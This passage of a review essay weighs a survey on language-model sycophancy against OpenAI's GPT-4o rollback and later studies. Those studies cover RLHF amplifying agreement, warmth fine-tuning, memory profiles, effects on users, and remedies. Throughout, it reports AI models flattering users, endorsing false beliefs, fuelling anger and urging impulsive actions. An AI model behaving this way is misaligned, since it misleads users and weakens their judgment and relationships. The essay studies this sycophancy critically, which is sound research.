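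The survey also gives no effect size for any remedy. Malmqvist writes that synthetic data can "significantly reduce" sycophancy, which could mean the 4.7% reduction on opinion questions or the near-perfect scores on false sums. The results for contrastive decoding vary as widely. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues combine it with two other adjustments. On one set of yes-or-no questions, leading wording cut Qwen-VL's accuracy from 82.2% to 49.0%, and the combined method raised it to 85.6%, higher than with neutral wording. On questions about real-world scenes, CogVLM2's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 9.2% and recovered only to 47.7%. These figures came too late for the survey, but they show that a developer choosing a remedy can learn little from the word "promising". The survey mentions multi-agent approaches only in its conclusion and does not describe them.

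Some of this is excusable. A short survey need not supply new data or report every result, and the Springer edition may have corrected some of the names. The broad claims also have support, since synthetic data reduced sycophancy in Google's models, and Sharma and colleagues found that raters favor agreement. A reader who ignores the names and follows the citation numbers will reach the right paper for the training environments and for contrastive decoding. The three metrics can also be traced, because their actual source is elsewhere in the reference list. But the list has no entry under Singhal for the factuality-length metric or the adjusted preference model, and the paper cited by number contains neither.

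## How the survey's explanation fares against the GPT-4o rollback and later studies

Malmqvist's survey may be right about the causes of sycophancy even if it credits its sources carelessly. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o rollback provides one test of the survey's account, and later experiments provide several more.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI gave its account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their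 anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

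An invented example shows how this can happen. A user wants to quit a job tomorrow without a plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and an agreeable answer 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Frank answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
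| 40% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training still favors the frank answer at a weight of 20%, but favors the agreeable one at 40%. Two changes that each raised the weight by 20 points would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make training favor the agreeable answer. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights, and some of its changes were not reward signals at all, so the real interaction was probably more complicated.

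### Why testing missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group trying the new model with those of other users. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage it. The company gave more weight to the users' favorable reactions than to the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

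OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. The tests may also have favored agreeable models, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers, and usage. If users like agreement, an agreeable model will receive more reward in training and then score better in the tests meant to catch training errors. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to allow personality problems to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

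Malmqvist had warned that a reward model which "places too much emphasis on user satisfaction or agreement" could teach a language model to prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. The episode supports that warning, though Sharma and colleagues had published evidence for the same idea a year before the survey. OpenAI named no research paper in its post, so there is no reason to think the survey influenced the company's diagnosis.

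The survey is much less helpful on the rest of the episode. Malmqvist does not discuss how a company decides whether to release a model, or what happens when a chatbot remembers its users. His list of harms includes misinformation and a lack of constructive pushback, which might limit a user's personal growth, but a chatbot that fuels anger or urges impulsive acts is a more immediate danger. His remedies include adjusting the system prompt, which was OpenAI's first response, but not going back to an older model, which was the decisive step.

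### When training on preferences increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the model's answers agreed with it before training. The change in that share is:

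$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the average over those that correct the user. Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and decreases if it is smaller.

Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user before training, and each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 while each correction earns 0. Training raises agreement to 54% with $\beta$ at 1 and to 76% with $\beta$ at 2. If the rewards were swapped, training with $\beta$ at 1 would cut agreement to 14%.

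The factor $p(1-p)$ connects two causes that Malmqvist lists separately, RLHF and a lack of grounded knowledge. If a model knew the answer well enough to agree with the false belief only 1% of the time, the training that took the other model from 30% to 54% would raise its rate to just 2.7%. Biased rewards therefore change an uncertain model's answers more than a confident model's, although very strong training could still change the latter.

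Whether the rewards favor agreement depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so a simple majority of raters in favor of agreement is not enough. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the agreeing answer wins to the chance that it loses. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative (−0.09) and the reward will favor correction, because the raters' strong rejection of agreement in the tenth kind outweighs their mild preference for it in the other nine.

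Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. For each question with a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then let a model answer without telling it whether to endorse or correct the belief, and kept the highest-scoring of several attempts. More attempts increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This may help explain why earlier studies found that RLHF increased sycophancy in some cases and not in others. The calculation assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, but it correctly predicted the direction of the change in this test.

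Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares any misconception in it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. If the conjecture is right, the signal that OpenAI added for GPT-4o was riskier than ratings from independent raters.

They also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

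$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example above, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The penalty requires a program that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, and it does not reduce the original 30%. Their work supports Malmqvist's claim that RLHF can make sycophancy worse and specifies when this happens.

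### Warmth as another route

Developers can also make a model more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

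The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when a user expressed an emotion and suggested a wrong answer, and 6.8 points when the user did neither. More than half of the 12.1-point gap therefore had nothing to do with agreeing with the user; warmth made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic. Sadness had an especially harmful effect, widening the gap to 11.9 points even when the user didn't suggest a wrong answer.

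Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did.

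This result fits the survey's point about training data, since training on friendly writing seems to have also taught the models to agree with users. But it does not clearly show that data alone can cause sycophancy. The five models had already gone through their developers' post-training, so the warm examples may have strengthened a habit learned from raters. Malmqvist mentions only the reverse risk, cautioning that reducing sycophancy should not stop a model from observing "appropriate social niceties".

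### What memory adds

Malmqvist left personalization and long interactions to future research, and Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students ask a chatbot their usual questions for two weeks, about 90 each. Then they asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

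The models answered with no background, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile that summarized the student based on that history. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without background and the change, in percentage points, when the researchers added the history or the profile.

| Model | No background | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
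| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

A memory profile, which is a short summary of the user, raised sycophancy far more in three of the models than the full conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Some of the effect also has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of similar length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figures are less reliable than the rest because the model produced gibberish with many of the histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

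In a second experiment, two of the models explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Background made the explanations match more closely only when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. But it increased agreement about a quarrel whether or not the model understood the student's personality, so the two forms of sycophancy seem to depend on different things.

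OpenAI had written that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence of one, although they used a simple memory of their own design, and commercial systems may work differently. Their study goes well beyond the survey and gives a reason to distrust tests that ask a model a single question with no history, as most of the methods Malmqvist covers do.

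### Effects on users

Malmqvist's section on harms is short and cites no experiment in which people used a sycophantic model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

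Participants who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given endorsing advice.

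A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgments. This is compatible with the findings on warmth training, because that training changes what a model says as well as how it says it. When people were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

The researchers didn't include a neutral model for comparison because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more conciliatory, rather than endorsement making them less so. "Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for people's willingness to use the model again after one session, which is what the researchers measured.

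Malmqvist lists lost trust among the harms of sycophancy because he expects users to discover false or inconsistent answers. In these experiments, however, people trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. The expectation and the results could both be true, since participants had little opportunity to discover that the model would have endorsed almost anyone. But a company that relies on user complaints may take a long time to notice the problem, and GPT-4o's favorable A/B tests are unsurprising given these ratings.

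Cheng and colleagues cite the survey among works that measured sycophancy "narrowly as agreement with explicit claims". This description fits the survey's formulas but not its definition of sycophancy.

### Remedies and newer models

The simplest remedy in the later literature is to phrase a prompt as a question instead of a statement, which the UK AI Security Institute tested in *Ask Don't Tell*. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in response to the questions. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the statements, and "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe".

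The researchers then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy substantially more than an instruction not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting. Contrastive decoding, one of Malmqvist's preferred remedies, also relies on a neutral version of what the user wrote, but it requires access to the model's internal scores, whereas anyone can rephrase a statement as a question without that access. The study thus supports the idea behind contrastive decoding and offers a version that is much easier to use, though it tested only single, artificial prompts that have no clear correct answer.

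Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in actual use. Anthropic used automated tools to pick out about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice as high as when they did not.

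Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users push back. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

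This is encouraging for Malmqvist's proposal to train on synthetic data and bears on his question of whether remedies carry over to other tasks, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and does not claim that the new data caused the improvement. A Claude model also did the grading, so the figures would not include any flattery that Claude fails to recognize. Anthropic has released newer models since.

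Studies disagree on whether newer models are less sycophantic. In the British study, GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in a Russian article, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, that Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that sycophancy had grown. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, while agreeing with the user was one of three that had become worse. The findings may differ because each group measured a different behavior. GPT 5.1, for instance, was the only model in the two-week study that did not become significantly more sycophantic when given either a student's history or a memory profile. Yet with no background, it found no fault with the user in 41% of its answers about conflicts in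 which Reddit had blamed the person asking.
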